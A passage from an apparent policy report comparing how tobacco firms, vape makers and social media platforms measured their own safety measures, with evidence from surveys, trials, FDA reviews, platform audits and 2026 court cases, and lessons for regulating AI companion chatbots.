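This fits the survey results better. Low-risk pupils with high recall of "truth" had about twice the odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start. Recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" made no difference to that belief. Leaving out a fact doesn't make anybody smoke, but it can do harm if the weaker message replaces a better one or makes teenagers trust the company. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* (2023) cites a 2009 study in which young people who remembered Philip Morris's campaign viewed cigarette companies more favorably, even after the ads went off the air.

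This evidence supports only the modest conclusion that the companies' youth campaigns had no demonstrated benefit. The US Surgeon General wrote similarly in 2012 that the programmes "have not demonstrated an impact on the initiation or prevalence of smoking". The claim that they caused teenagers to smoke depends mainly on one intention question, a survey of what teenagers remembered and an implausibly large effect from parent advertisements. Later accounts tend to overstate it. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy, in *Anti-Smoking Ads Encourage Smoking*, reported that pupils who watched the parent advertisements were 12 percent more likely to "become smokers", but Wakefield's team had asked whether pupils had smoked in the past 30 days. Gilmore and colleagues write that the programmes either had no impact or increased youth smoking, and they cite only Wakefield's study for this.

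### Success measured in laws avoided

The internal documents show the campaigns' purpose much more clearly than the surveys show their effect. In 1991 Philip Morris said it would judge its "youth initiatives" by whether they led to a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed" against its sales and marketing, and to the passage of laws that favoured the industry. In the mid-1980s, the Tobacco Institute had asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programmes as a legislative tool. Landman and her co-authors found no industry study of whether any programme reduced smoking.

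A 1995 draft speech for the president of Philip Morris also warned that the company would face severe marketing restrictions "in a very short time" unless it quickly showed that it was taking responsibility for teenagers' access to cigarettes. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, concluded from documents like this one that the companies seemed to have designed their youth programmes for public relations rather than to prevent smoking.

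These documents are damaging mainly because they show how the companies chose to measure success. A company that judges its programme by the number of bills in state legislatures will keep a programme that stops bills, whether or not it stops smoking. Philip Morris had $100 million a year to spend and could easily have afforded to test its campaign by showing it in some towns and not others, then comparing how many teenagers started smoking.

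Research on government campaigns shows that such an evaluation is practical even without random assignment. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) followed 5,185 young people for about two years to evaluate a campaign by the US Food and Drug Administration. They asked those who had never smoked at the outset whether they had since started, and found an association between the campaign and lower odds of starting.

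### JUUL goes to school

The e-cigarette company JUUL tried something similar in classrooms. Documents that a congressional subcommittee published in July 2019 show that it paid schools at least $10,000 for access to pupils during school hours, in summer school and on Saturdays. Children caught vaping could attend the Saturday programme instead of receiving the usual punishment. JUUL supplied the lessons and snacks, and House Oversight Democrats found that it also secured the right to collect information about the pupils.

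JUUL also paid $134,000 for a five-week summer camp for 80 children, or nearly $1,700 a child, according to House Oversight Democrats' *New Documents Show JUUL Deliberately Targeted Children*. The organisers recruited children as young as eight, from grade 3 upwards. JUUL's own documents describe the programmes as "eerily similar" to those of the big cigarette makers, and some of its executives objected to the work in schools.

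JUUL's chief administrative officer, Ashley Gould, gave the subcommittee a more innocent account. She said the company had seen news reports in 2017 of young people using its product, and that retired principals and superintendents had advised it to write a curriculum and approach schools. JUUL ended the programme in the autumn of 2018 because it was "not well received", according to Stops With Me's *Juul Under Fire for Allegedly Hijacking Teen Anti-Smoking Curriculum*. Congressional Digest's *Juul and the Nicotine Epidemic* (2019) reports that the company maintained the lessons were meant to teach pupils about the dangers of nicotine addiction.

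An email quoted by the trade magazine MM+M supports part of this, since it lists nicotine's effect on the brain among the topics. In that respect, JUUL planned to go further than "Think. Don't Smoke" had. But researchers who reviewed the curriculum found that it wasn't based on evidence, didn't adequately address the harms of products like JUUL, and left out marketing's role in teenage vaping.

The documents cover payments and access, but don't show whether the children who attended went on to vape more or less than others, so we can't assume that the lessons recruited customers. Still, it would be a mistake to let a company pay for time alone with its most vulnerable potential customers, and collect their details, without requiring it to find out how the lessons affect them.

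### What carries over to other industries

The tobacco record suggests looking first at what a company measures. Counts of advertisements broadcast, brochures printed and classrooms visited show only that a message went out. Similarly, if a chatbot company pays for lessons on using AI safely, the number of pupils reached doesn't show whether the lessons protect anyone. To show that, the company would need to report how many pupils later run into trouble, compared with pupils in schools still waiting for the lessons.

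It also matters who can change the message. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, describe how Philip Morris agreed in 2001 to fund an addiction treatment centre that wanted to help teenagers quit. The centre had picked an American Lung Association course with promising early results: 22 percent of participants had quit after six months. The association refused to work with Philip Morris's money, so the centre looked for a replacement. Levy apparently raised concerns about how such courses portrayed the industry, and the centre then compared them on that point and reported that one "in no way bashes the tobacco industry". Levy replied that she wasn't trying to change any course and only wanted one that worked. The centre ended up with a course that didn't criticise tobacco companies.

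The centre knew who was paying and adjusted its proposals without anyone having to censor them. Letting outside experts write a safety programme therefore protects the programme only if the company can't withdraw funding when it dislikes the content.

The hardest thing to judge is which other measures a company's campaign replaces. Suppose 100,000 teenagers start smoking each year, and the campaign would stop 2,000 of them while a new tobacco tax would stop 10,000. Over five years, the campaign would prevent 10,000 teenagers from smoking. If it also persuaded lawmakers to delay the tax by one year, another 10,000 would start, cancelling that gain. A campaign that prevented no one from smoking would do harm if it delayed the tax by even a month.

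Nobody knows how long the real campaigns delayed regulation. Landman and colleagues found that the industry used its youth programmes to fight taxes, smoke-free laws and marketing restrictions around the world, but legislatures usually have several reasons for voting down a tax. The industry's substitutes for government measures could be poor. In California, shops that displayed the industry's voluntary "We Card" signs sold cigarettes to minors much more often than shops with government signs, although the two groups of shops may have differed in other ways.

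The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry, and its guidelines call for them to reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements with tobacco companies. Gilmore and her co-authors want similar rules for other industries. A complete ban on cooperation would have serious drawbacks where a product is useful and the company holds most of the data, but lawmakers can avoid the worst of the problem without a ban. They can welcome a company's safety programme and still pass the law, since a programme that protects people will be worth running afterwards.

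## Counting new users: safer cigarettes, vaping and the population test

Tobacco companies also responded to health fears by changing the cigarette. As evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew in the 1950s, they promoted filtered cigarettes, and later "light" ones, to smokers who might otherwise have quit. Light cigarettes did so little for smokers' health that US law now requires a company to show that a new tobacco product benefits the whole population, including people who have never smoked.

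### Low tar on the machine

Tar is the residue of tobacco smoke and contains many of the chemicals that cause cancer. From 1967 the FTC measured it with a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to the butt. In tests of this kind, the average American cigarette's tar fell from about 37 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s.

Much of the fall came from tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine puffed at a fixed rate, but smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they took bigger or more frequent puffs and inhaled more deeply. Many also covered the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes were there. Researchers call this *compensatory smoking*. Craving nicotine is enough to cause it, so a smoker doesn't need to feel safer first, unlike a driver who speeds up because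 of an airbag.

Jarvis and colleagues (2001), in *Nicotine Yield From Machine-Smoked Cigarettes and Nicotine Intakes in Smokers*, used saliva samples from about 2,000 English smokers to estimate how much nicotine they took in. Brands that averaged 0.14 milligrams of nicotine per cigarette in machine tests gave smokers about 1.17 milligrams, and brands that averaged 0.91 gave them about 1.31. A more than sixfold difference in machine yield therefore corresponded to a 12 percent difference in intake.

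The results for disease were similar. *Cigarette Tar Yields in Relation to Mortality From Lung Cancer* (Harris, Thun and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 900,000 American adults for six years. Smokers of unfiltered, high-tar cigarettes had the highest risk of dying from lung cancer, so filters may have helped somewhat. But among smokers of filtered cigarettes, the risk was about the same whether the tar rating was medium, low or very low. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of one type of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma. Ventilated filters are one suspected cause.

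Light cigarettes also gave worried smokers an alternative to quitting. In *Cessation Among Smokers of "Light" Cigarettes* (2006), Tindle and colleagues found that people who had switched to light cigarettes for their health had roughly half the odds of having quit, compared with smokers who had never used them. The most addicted smokers may have been the most likely to try light cigarettes, so the survey doesn't prove that switching kept people smoking. But if a "safer" product is about as harmful as the original, every person who uses it instead of quitting adds to total harm, with no gain elsewhere to offset it.

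Gladys Kessler, the judge who criticised the companies' youth programmes, also ruled in 2006 that they had falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful, even though they knew smokers compensated for the reduced nicotine. She barred them from using "light", "low tar" and similar terms. Congress extended the ban to all manufacturers in 2009, except where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives permission, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

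### When the safer product really is safer

E-cigarettes, or vapes, heat a nicotine liquid into a mist without burning tobacco. The best evidence that they help smokers quit comes from randomised trials. Hajek and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to either an e-cigarette or nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. Both groups received weekly support. A year later, 18.0 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 percent of the nicotine-replacement group.

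However, of those who had quit cigarettes, 80 percent in the e-cigarette group were still using their product after a year, compared with 9 percent in the nicotine replacement group. The Cochrane review *Electronic Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation*, which pools trials like this one, rates the evidence that e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement does as high-certainty. The difference is roughly three or four extra quitters for every 100 people who try.

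Swedish men use a lot of snus, a moist tobacco tucked under the lip. They smoke much less than most European men and have unusually low death rates from lung cancer. Sweden also taxed and restricted cigarettes, so snus doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, a large share of the population has used a less harmful tobacco product for decades without a public health disaster.

Gartner and colleagues (2007) estimated in *Assessment of Swedish Snus for Tobacco Harm Reduction* that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to offset the health gain from one smoker who switched to it instead of continuing to smoke. The number is that high only because snus is so much less harmful than cigarettes. With light cigarettes, very few new users would have been enough to cancel any benefit from switching.

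### How many teenagers vape

A trial of smokers who want to quit doesn't measure effects on teenagers who have never smoked. In the United States, vaping among high-school students rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 27.5 percent in 2019. Richardson (2025), in *FDA's Authorization of Juul Is a Big Step Backward*, blames this rise largely on JUUL. The table gives the share of students who had vaped in the past 30 days, from the National Youth Tobacco Survey.

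| Year | High school | Middle school |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.7% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The 2025 figures amount to about 1.44 million young people. Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026), in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*, report that more than a quarter of them vaped every day and that 89 percent used flavours other than tobacco. Only 36 percent of the schools approached took part in the 2025 survey, so the small drop since 2024 may not be real. The drop since 2019 is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

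Nobody knows exactly what caused the decline in teenage vaping. The FDA thinks it helped by prioritising enforcement against flavoured cartridges like JUUL's from early 2020. But Congress had just raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and an outbreak of lung injuries had frightened people away from vaping. Some teenagers switched to disposable devices, which the enforcement policy largely left alone. The share of high-school vapers using them rose from 2.4 to 26.5 percent in a year.

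The harm from teenage vaping is also hard to estimate. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but they may be those who would have smoked anyway. High-school smoking also fell between 2017 and 2019, even as vaping more than doubled. If some teenagers vaped instead of smoking, they should be counted on the benefit side of the calculation.

### The population test

The law that banned the word "light" also gave the FDA authority over new tobacco products. A company must show that selling its product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has to consider both users and non-users, including whether the product makes existing tobacco users more or less likely to quit and other people more or less likely to start. If the company fails to show a net benefit, the FDA must reject the product.

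Suppose 1,000 smokers buy a new vape and 180 of them give up cigarettes completely. Sixty of the 180 would have quit without it and used no nicotine. The other 820 go on smoking as before. If continued smoking does 1 unit of harm per person and the vape does 5 percent as much, the product prevents 114 units of harm among the 120 extra quitters and adds 3 among the 60 who would have quit anyway, for a net gain of 111. The table shows how many new users would cancel that gain, with a second column in case the vape is more harmful than expected.

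| | Vape 5% as harmful as smoking | Vape 20% as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No new user goes on to smoke | 2,220 | 420 |
| One in ten goes on to smoke because of the vape | about 770 | 300 |

Under the least favourable assumptions, the product can gain only about a seventh as many new users before it does net harm as it can under the most favourable ones. Both unknowns, the long-term harm of vaping and its effect on later smoking, take decades to measure properly. The example also treats everybody alike, although a 15-year-old who starts vaping may do so for far longer than a 55-year-old who switches.

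To pass the real test, a company has to submit evidence on the product's ingredients, emissions, manufacturing, addictiveness and toxicity, who is likely to use it, and how the company will market it. Because flavours attract teenagers, the FDA has generally also wanted proof that a flavoured vape helps smokers switch or cut down *more* than a tobacco-flavoured one does. The equivalent in the companion-mode example is to ask whether a safer version would do the job just as well, rather than to compare the riskier version with nothing.

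### One refusal and one approval

Many applicants didn't meet this requirement. The FDA's *TPL Review of PMTAs* for one company's flavoured vapes explains that the application contained neither a randomised trial nor a study following users over time that could show an advantage over tobacco flavour. The company had submitted other evidence of benefit, but the FDA found it too weak to outweigh the known appeal of flavours to the young. The FDA refused the application because the company hadn't shown the required benefit, which didn't establish that the products were harmful overall.

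JUUL applied to the FDA in July 2020 with more than 110 studies (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes in Tobacco and Menthol Flavors*). In June 2022 the FDA refused, citing gaps and conflicts in the toxicology data, including on chemicals that might leach from the pods. A day later a court put the refusal on hold (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Update*, 2022), which let JUUL keep selling. The FDA withdrew its refusal in 2024 and asked for more information. In July 2025 it authorized the original device with tobacco and menthol pods.

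The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025) contains the evidence that decided the case. The estimated cancer risk from the pods was less than 5 percent of that from a reference cigarette. In a two-year company study of adult smokers, 38 to 52 percent switched completely to JUUL, depending on the analysis. The FDA compared this with success rates of 5 to 6 percent for quitting unaided and 8 to 9 percent for nicotine replacement.

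That comparison probably makes JUUL look more effective than it is, because the study had no randomly assigned control group and was therefore open to selection bias. In JUUL's own randomised online trial, about 18 percent of those using the tobacco pods switched, which would still be a good result but is less than half the headline figure.

The case for menthol was narrower. After adjusting for other differences, smokers who used menthol pods were 11 to 15 percent more likely to switch from cigarettes than those who used tobacco pods. If 40 percent of smokers switched with tobacco pods, 44 to 46 percent would switch with menthol. The FDA decided that this advantage outweighed the extra risk to teenagers. In 2024, 12.6 percent of teenagers who vaped had used JUUL in the past month. The agency acknowledged that people new to nicotine would probably absorb as much of it from JUUL as from cigarettes,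 and go on to use JUUL regularly.

JUUL's forecast of lives saved was much less convincing. The company's model predicted that e-cigarettes of all brands would prevent 2.5 million early deaths in the United States by 2100. JUUL assumed it would hold 35 to 50 percent of the market, and so credited itself with preventing 875,000 to 1.25 million of those deaths. The FDA's reviewers called that share implausible because JUUL's actual share had fallen from 27.7 percent in 2022 to 17.8 percent in 2024. At 17.8 percent, the same method gives about 445,000 deaths prevented. The reviewers also thought JUUL had probably chosen some inputs that favoured vaping, but they still found the model informative.

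Glantz (2025), in *FDA ignores current science to give Juul a pass*, objected to the approval because most of the research the FDA cited dated from before 2020. Richardson warned that the decision could reverse the fall in teenage vaping. The survey figures don't yet show whether this has happened, because the 2025 survey ended three months before the approval.

### Fruit flavours behind an age lock

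In May 2026 the FDA approved fruit-flavoured vapes for the first time, because of a safety measure. To use a vape from the company Glas, a customer has to prove their age with a government-issued ID and pair the device with a phone. The vape stops working away from the phone, and an app makes random biometric checks on the user. The FDA (2026) said most adults in the company's research had managed the age check, while teenagers and young adults could not.

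An FDA memo covered by Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, shows that Glas's mango and blueberry flavours were not significantly better than tobacco flavour at getting smokers to switch. Under the FDA's usual approach, that would have counted heavily against them. But according to the memo, the FDA did not require Glas to prove any extra benefit for adults, because it expected few teenagers to get past the lock.

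One reasonable argument for this is that fruit flavours could help more people quit even if they work no better for each user, because a study of people who already vape can miss smokers who would never try a tobacco-flavoured vape. But then somebody should measure how many extra smokers try vaping because of the fruit flavours. Without that measurement, the FDA has accepted a riskier flavour in exchange for a lock, with no evidence that the flavour does any additional good.

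The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the lock works outside a study. Many teenagers get their vapes from friends, and an older friend can pass the age check honestly. The biometric checks should make sharing harder, but we can only learn how often teenagers get round them from real use. Glas has to track this and report the results to the FDA. The memo was six pages long, compared with more than 90 for JUUL, and did not include the number of smokers Glas had studied.

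In August 2026 the FDA approved JUUL2, a new version of JUUL's device, with tobacco and menthol pods. After six weeks, 19.9 to 34.6 percent of smokers using the tobacco pods had stopped smoking, as had 28.4 to 49.3 percent of those using menthol, according to Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026). JUUL2 also has an optional age lock. An adult who buys a vape for a teenager can leave the lock off, so it does little to protect teenagers who get vapes this way. JUUL now wants approval for more flavours, as Perrone (2026) reports in *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology*. If the FDA relies on an age lock to allow them, the lock should be compulsory.

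In August 2026 a federal appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals of more than 1.2 million vaping products, as Anderson (2026) reports in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*. The court held that the repeated refusals amounted to a rule, the stricter one for flavours, which the agency should have put out for public comment first. Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* reports that the FDA must reconsider the rule or adopt it properly. The court objected to the procedure and left open whether demanding proof of extra benefit is a good idea.

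### Could the same test work for AI?

The most useful feature of the tobacco test, if applied to AI, is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that wanted to add a companion mode to its chatbot would have to show that the mode and its safeguards did more good than harm, and missing data would count against it. At present, the public often has to show harm after the launch, using data that the company holds. The test would also make the company count the effects on people who had never used a companion chatbot, as well as on existing users who might switch from a worse one.

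The FDA's comparison with tobacco flavour would also be worth copying. If a less risky version of the companion mode gave adults most of the benefit, the company should have to justify the extra risk of the full version.

JUUL waited almost five years for its approval, and a review that long would be far too slow for chatbots, which change quickly. The delay didn't keep JUUL away from customers either, since it stayed on sale while its case went through the FDA and the courts. An approval also covers a particular device and particular pods, whereas a small chatbot update that nobody thinks to report might change how long lonely people stay in a conversation.

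Forecasting how many people would use a new AI feature would be harder than forecasting use was for JUUL, which had sold its product for years when it applied and still badly overestimated its future share. The feature might attract one percent of users or half of them. A company could reduce the uncertainty by releasing it to a limited group first, but a small trial can't show how many people would use it once their friends do.

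The benefits are also harder to define for AI than for vapes. With vapes, the FDA can mostly ask whether smokers give up cigarettes. With AI, there is no single, much more harmful product that most users ought to give up. Some people will use a companion chatbot instead of a worse one, others instead of seeing friends, and others for company they would not otherwise have had. A regulator would have to decide how to value each of these uses before it could say whether the population was better off.

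A demanding test mainly restrains the companies that submit to it. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, yet teenagers who vape mostly use unauthorised disposables from China. In the 2025 survey, 64 percent of young vapers had used one disposable brand, Geek Bar. Strict rules for large American AI companies could similarly push some users towards foreign services or models run on their own computers. A regulator would have to count the harm from those as well.

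## Checking safeguards after launch: the record of online platforms

Social media companies can launch a product without asking a regulator first, so most checking happens while people are using it. The companies' *trust and safety* teams do this work. They write the rules on what users may post, build software that finds violations, answer complaints and design protective tools such as parental controls.

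The companies also hold most of the evidence on whether these tools work. A platform records what each user saw, who messaged them and how long they stayed, and it can compare users who have a new feature with a group from whom it was withheld. Outsiders see almost none of this data, and complaints are a poor substitute. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) cites an estimate by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, that fewer than 1 percent of users report their harmful experiences and only 2 percent of those who report get help. A fall in complaints could mean that users are safer or that they have given up complaining.

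### Two products for children under 13

Facebook released Messenger Kids in the United States in December 2017, for children aged 6 to 12. Its main app didn't accept anyone under 13, partly because US law requires a parent's consent before a company collects a younger child's data. In Messenger Kids, a parent set up the account and approved every contact. The approval list was a safeguard that also let Facebook serve an age group it otherwise could not.

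In 2019 Facebook admitted that children had been in group chats with people their parents had not approved. The approval check worked for chats between two people but failed in groups, where a child's approved friend could bring in strangers. Facebook closed the chats and told the parents. The FTC later alleged that the company had misled parents about this control from late 2017 until mid-2019. Anyone with a few test accounts could have found the flaw by trying to start a group.

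Facebook also planned a version of Instagram for children under 13. It paused the project in September 2021, after 44 attorneys general asked it to stop and the Wall Street Journal reported on the company's own research into Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued that children were already lying about their age to use the regular app and would be better off in one designed for them.

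That argument depends on how many children would have moved from the ordinary app and how many would have been new. If the children's version did half as much harm as the ordinary one, each new child would cancel the benefit from one child who moved. Only Facebook could estimate how many children under 13 were already using Instagram, which its rules prohibited.

### Testing Instagram as a teenager would

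In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers into Instagram Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can message them, filter sensitive content and tell users to leave after 60 minutes each day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Because teenagers were already on Instagram, the accounts mainly helped Meta keep them there, much as ChatGPT for Teens made existing use more acceptable. Meta said it wanted to "reassure parents". Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, notes that the launch came just before a congressional hearing on a child-safety bill that Meta opposed.

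Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, tested Meta's safety features for teenagers in March 2025, and again that June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research group. The team tested 47 of the 53 features listed on Meta's website. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and adult strangers, tried to use or evade each feature, and recorded their screens.

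| Grade | What it meant | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or evaded in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but with serious limitations | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as described | 8 (17%) |

Some of the failures were serious. In March, an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this by the summer, but the testers saw no sign that it had removed the conversations it should have blocked. A filter for offensive words let through an abusive comment from one test teenager to another. Instagram also encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, who could then message them.

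The grades are harsher than they look, because even a useful feature could get a yellow for reducing harm instead of preventing it, or for not being on by default. The total also counts every feature equally, although a working block on messages from strangers could matter more than ten minor tools. The advocacy groups involved want stricter laws, but Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse legislation. The screen recordings still make the individual failures hard to dispute.

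Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*. Meta also said that teenagers given the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. These are the right things to measure, but a few good defaults could produce all three improvements even if most of the features failed. Meta's statement also gave no figures, so nobody outside the company could tell how large the improvements were.

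A later audit of four platforms, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, found that 51 of 86 child-safety features did not work, were too hard to find or did not exist, according to an account published by the Social Science Research Council. On Snapchat, adults could find and message teenagers without restriction. New Mexico state investigators also used decoy accounts of children aged 14 and younger to build their case against Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case*.

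Testing as a user is cheap and doesn't need the company's permission. It can show that a safeguard fails, but not how many people the failure hurts. Béjar and his colleagues say they did not measure how often teenagers see harmful content or hear from strangers. Measuring that requires surveying real users or getting the platform's data.

### Counting exposure instead of features

Fairplay complains that Meta measures its safety work by the number of tools it has released. That number tends to rise every year whether or not teenagers are safer, and Meta's list included tools it had discontinued. A better measure would be the share of teenagers who received an unwanted sexual message in the past week.

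From July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act required platforms to protect children from harmful content. *Report on the use of age assurance*, a statutory review by the communications regulator Ofcom, found that age checks had increased significantly. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) compared what children saw before and after the new duties. Despite the additional checks, exposure to bullying, suicide and self-harm content had stayed level or risen, according to Safer Schools (2026), a child-protection service. Of those aged 11 to 17, 35 percent had come across harmful content while scrolling and only 1 percent had searched for it.

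Exposure might have risen more without the duties, so this doesn't prove that they failed. But the figures on scrolling are a reason to examine the feeds that platforms put together, where most of the harmful content came from. An age check protects a 14-year-old only if the platform then shows that child something different.

Some safeguards have done well in randomised tests of what users experience. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested a Twitter prompt that asked people to reconsider before posting something that looked offensive. Users shown the prompt posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than a control group. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and their posts drew fewer offensive replies. The benefit is modest, and a 6 percent increase in tweeting would roughly cancel it, but the comparison is fair.

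J. Nathan Matias found a larger effect on Reddit, in a science forum with 13 million subscribers. In a 2019 experiment, he displayed the forum's rules at the top of discussions randomly chosen from a total of 2,190. Newcomers in those discussions were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. Their participation also rose by 70 percent on average, probably in part because people who feared harassment felt safer joining.

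That is an enabling safety measure with unusually good evidence for both of its effects. Even so, newcomers may have broken the rules more often in total. With 70 percent more comments, the total falls only if the share that break the rules drops by more than 41 percent. A drop of 8 points is that large only if fewer than about one in five newcomers' comments broke the rules before. The experiment is still good news, because more people discussing science is a benefit in itself and moderators can delete bad comments. A forum where each bad comment did lasting damage might need to be more cautious.

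### What the 2026 trials decided

American courts spent much of 2026 on claims that social media had harmed minors.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, March | Jury verdict against Meta, $375 million penalty |
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles, March | Jury verdict against both, $6 million in damages |
| US states against Meta, Oakland, August | Settlement during the trial, $12.2 to $17.1 billion |
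| Two teenagers against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles, October and November | Settlements, no verdict |

New Mexico's case came closest to testing safety claims. The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to Newsday. The penalty was $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations at the rate of $5,000 each reported by TechRepublic. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*.

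In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM said she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine, and that addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts she saw, because US law shields platforms from liability for it. Both companies cited their safety features in their defence.

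The jurors found the companies negligent by ten votes to two and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta. But KGM only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and the verdict concerns one person. It doesn't establish how much harm the platforms do on average or whether any particular safeguard reduces it. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge has refused to overturn the verdict. Meta has appealed.

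The later cases produced no findings. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second of the two teenagers in the autumn trial just after jury selection began. Snap settled a few days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settling isn't an admission, because a company may pay just to avoid the risk of a worse verdict.

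The settlement with the states will probably change more for teenagers than either verdict. Fortune put the settlement at $18 billion. The Minnesota Attorney General (2026) gives a minimum of $12.2 billion, rising to $17.1 billion if companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms. Meta must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

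If other platforms accept similar terms, the time limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition makes sense because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok.

Meta must also accept an independent auditor with wide access to its information, and a court order forbids it to mislead people about its safety features. Both terms address the shortage of outside evidence. Another term requires Meta to respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Because a quick rejection counts as a response, this figure could easily make Meta look better than it is. The auditor should therefore check what happened to the teenagers who complained as well as how long they waited.

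### Craigslist's erotic services

Craigslist, a classified ads website, ran an "erotic services" section in the United States from 2002 to 2010. Sex workers used it to find clients, mostly illegally. In November 2008, after pressure from 40 attorneys general, Craigslist agreed to require a working phone number and a credit card payment from anyone who placed an ad there. The next year it renamed the section "adult services" and began reviewing each ad before it appeared.

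The checks made advertisers easier for the police to trace and helped Craigslist keep its adult section open for nearly two more years. They also brought in money. The AIM Group, a consultancy, estimated that the adult ads would earn Craigslist about $36 million in 2010. Attorneys general still accused the site of enabling trafficking, and it closed the section that September.

In *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024) conclude that Craigslist's erotic services section probably reduced murders of women by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes of women by 7 to 9 percent. Craigslist opened the section in different cities at different times, so they could compare changes in violence between cities that had it and cities that did not yet have it. They suggest that violence fell because sex workers moved indoors, screened clients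 better and found suitable clients more easily.

The Craigslist section may also have enlarged the sex trade. *Exploring "Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women"* (2019), a post by the sex workers' rights group COYOTE RI, quotes an earlier version of the study in which the researchers acknowledge this possibility. Their result already allows for such growth, because they counted murders of all women in a city, not murders per sex worker. If they are right and the number of transactions did rise, each transaction became safer by enough that violence still fell.

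The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe, however. The section could cut murders of women by 12 percent only if the people it protected would have made up at least 12 percent of the victims. In 2006 Devon Brewer and colleagues estimated that 2.7 percent of the women murdered in the United States between 1982 and 2000 were sex workers. They called this figure conservative, and the share may be higher in large cities. But the true share would have to be more than four times their estimate, even if Craigslist had prevented every murder of a sex worker. Other differences between the cities may explain part of the fall.

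Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, criticised an earlier version on other grounds, arguing that its explanation for the fall was speculative, that it ignored violence short of murder, and that results from Craigslist's early days don't apply to today's internet. The published version also covers rape, which partly answers the second complaint. It still can't show what happened to women forced into the trade, who may have had no chance to screen clients.

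We can't tell from any of this research whether the identity checks worked. Craigslist introduced them across the country at once, so there were no American cities without checks to compare against, and most of the section's expansion had already happened. The checks also identified the people placing ads, whereas the violence in the study would mostly have come from clients. A company could have cited the fall in murders as proof that verified advertising is safe, even though any benefit probably came from sex workers screening clients themselves.

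### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana became the first US state to require pornography sites to verify that visitors were 18 or over, for example with a government ID. Another 24 states have since passed similar laws. Sites that check ages can legally keep serving adults. Pornhub, the largest site, mostly chose instead to block everyone in those states, including adults. XVideos and XNXX, its two biggest competitors, ignored the laws.

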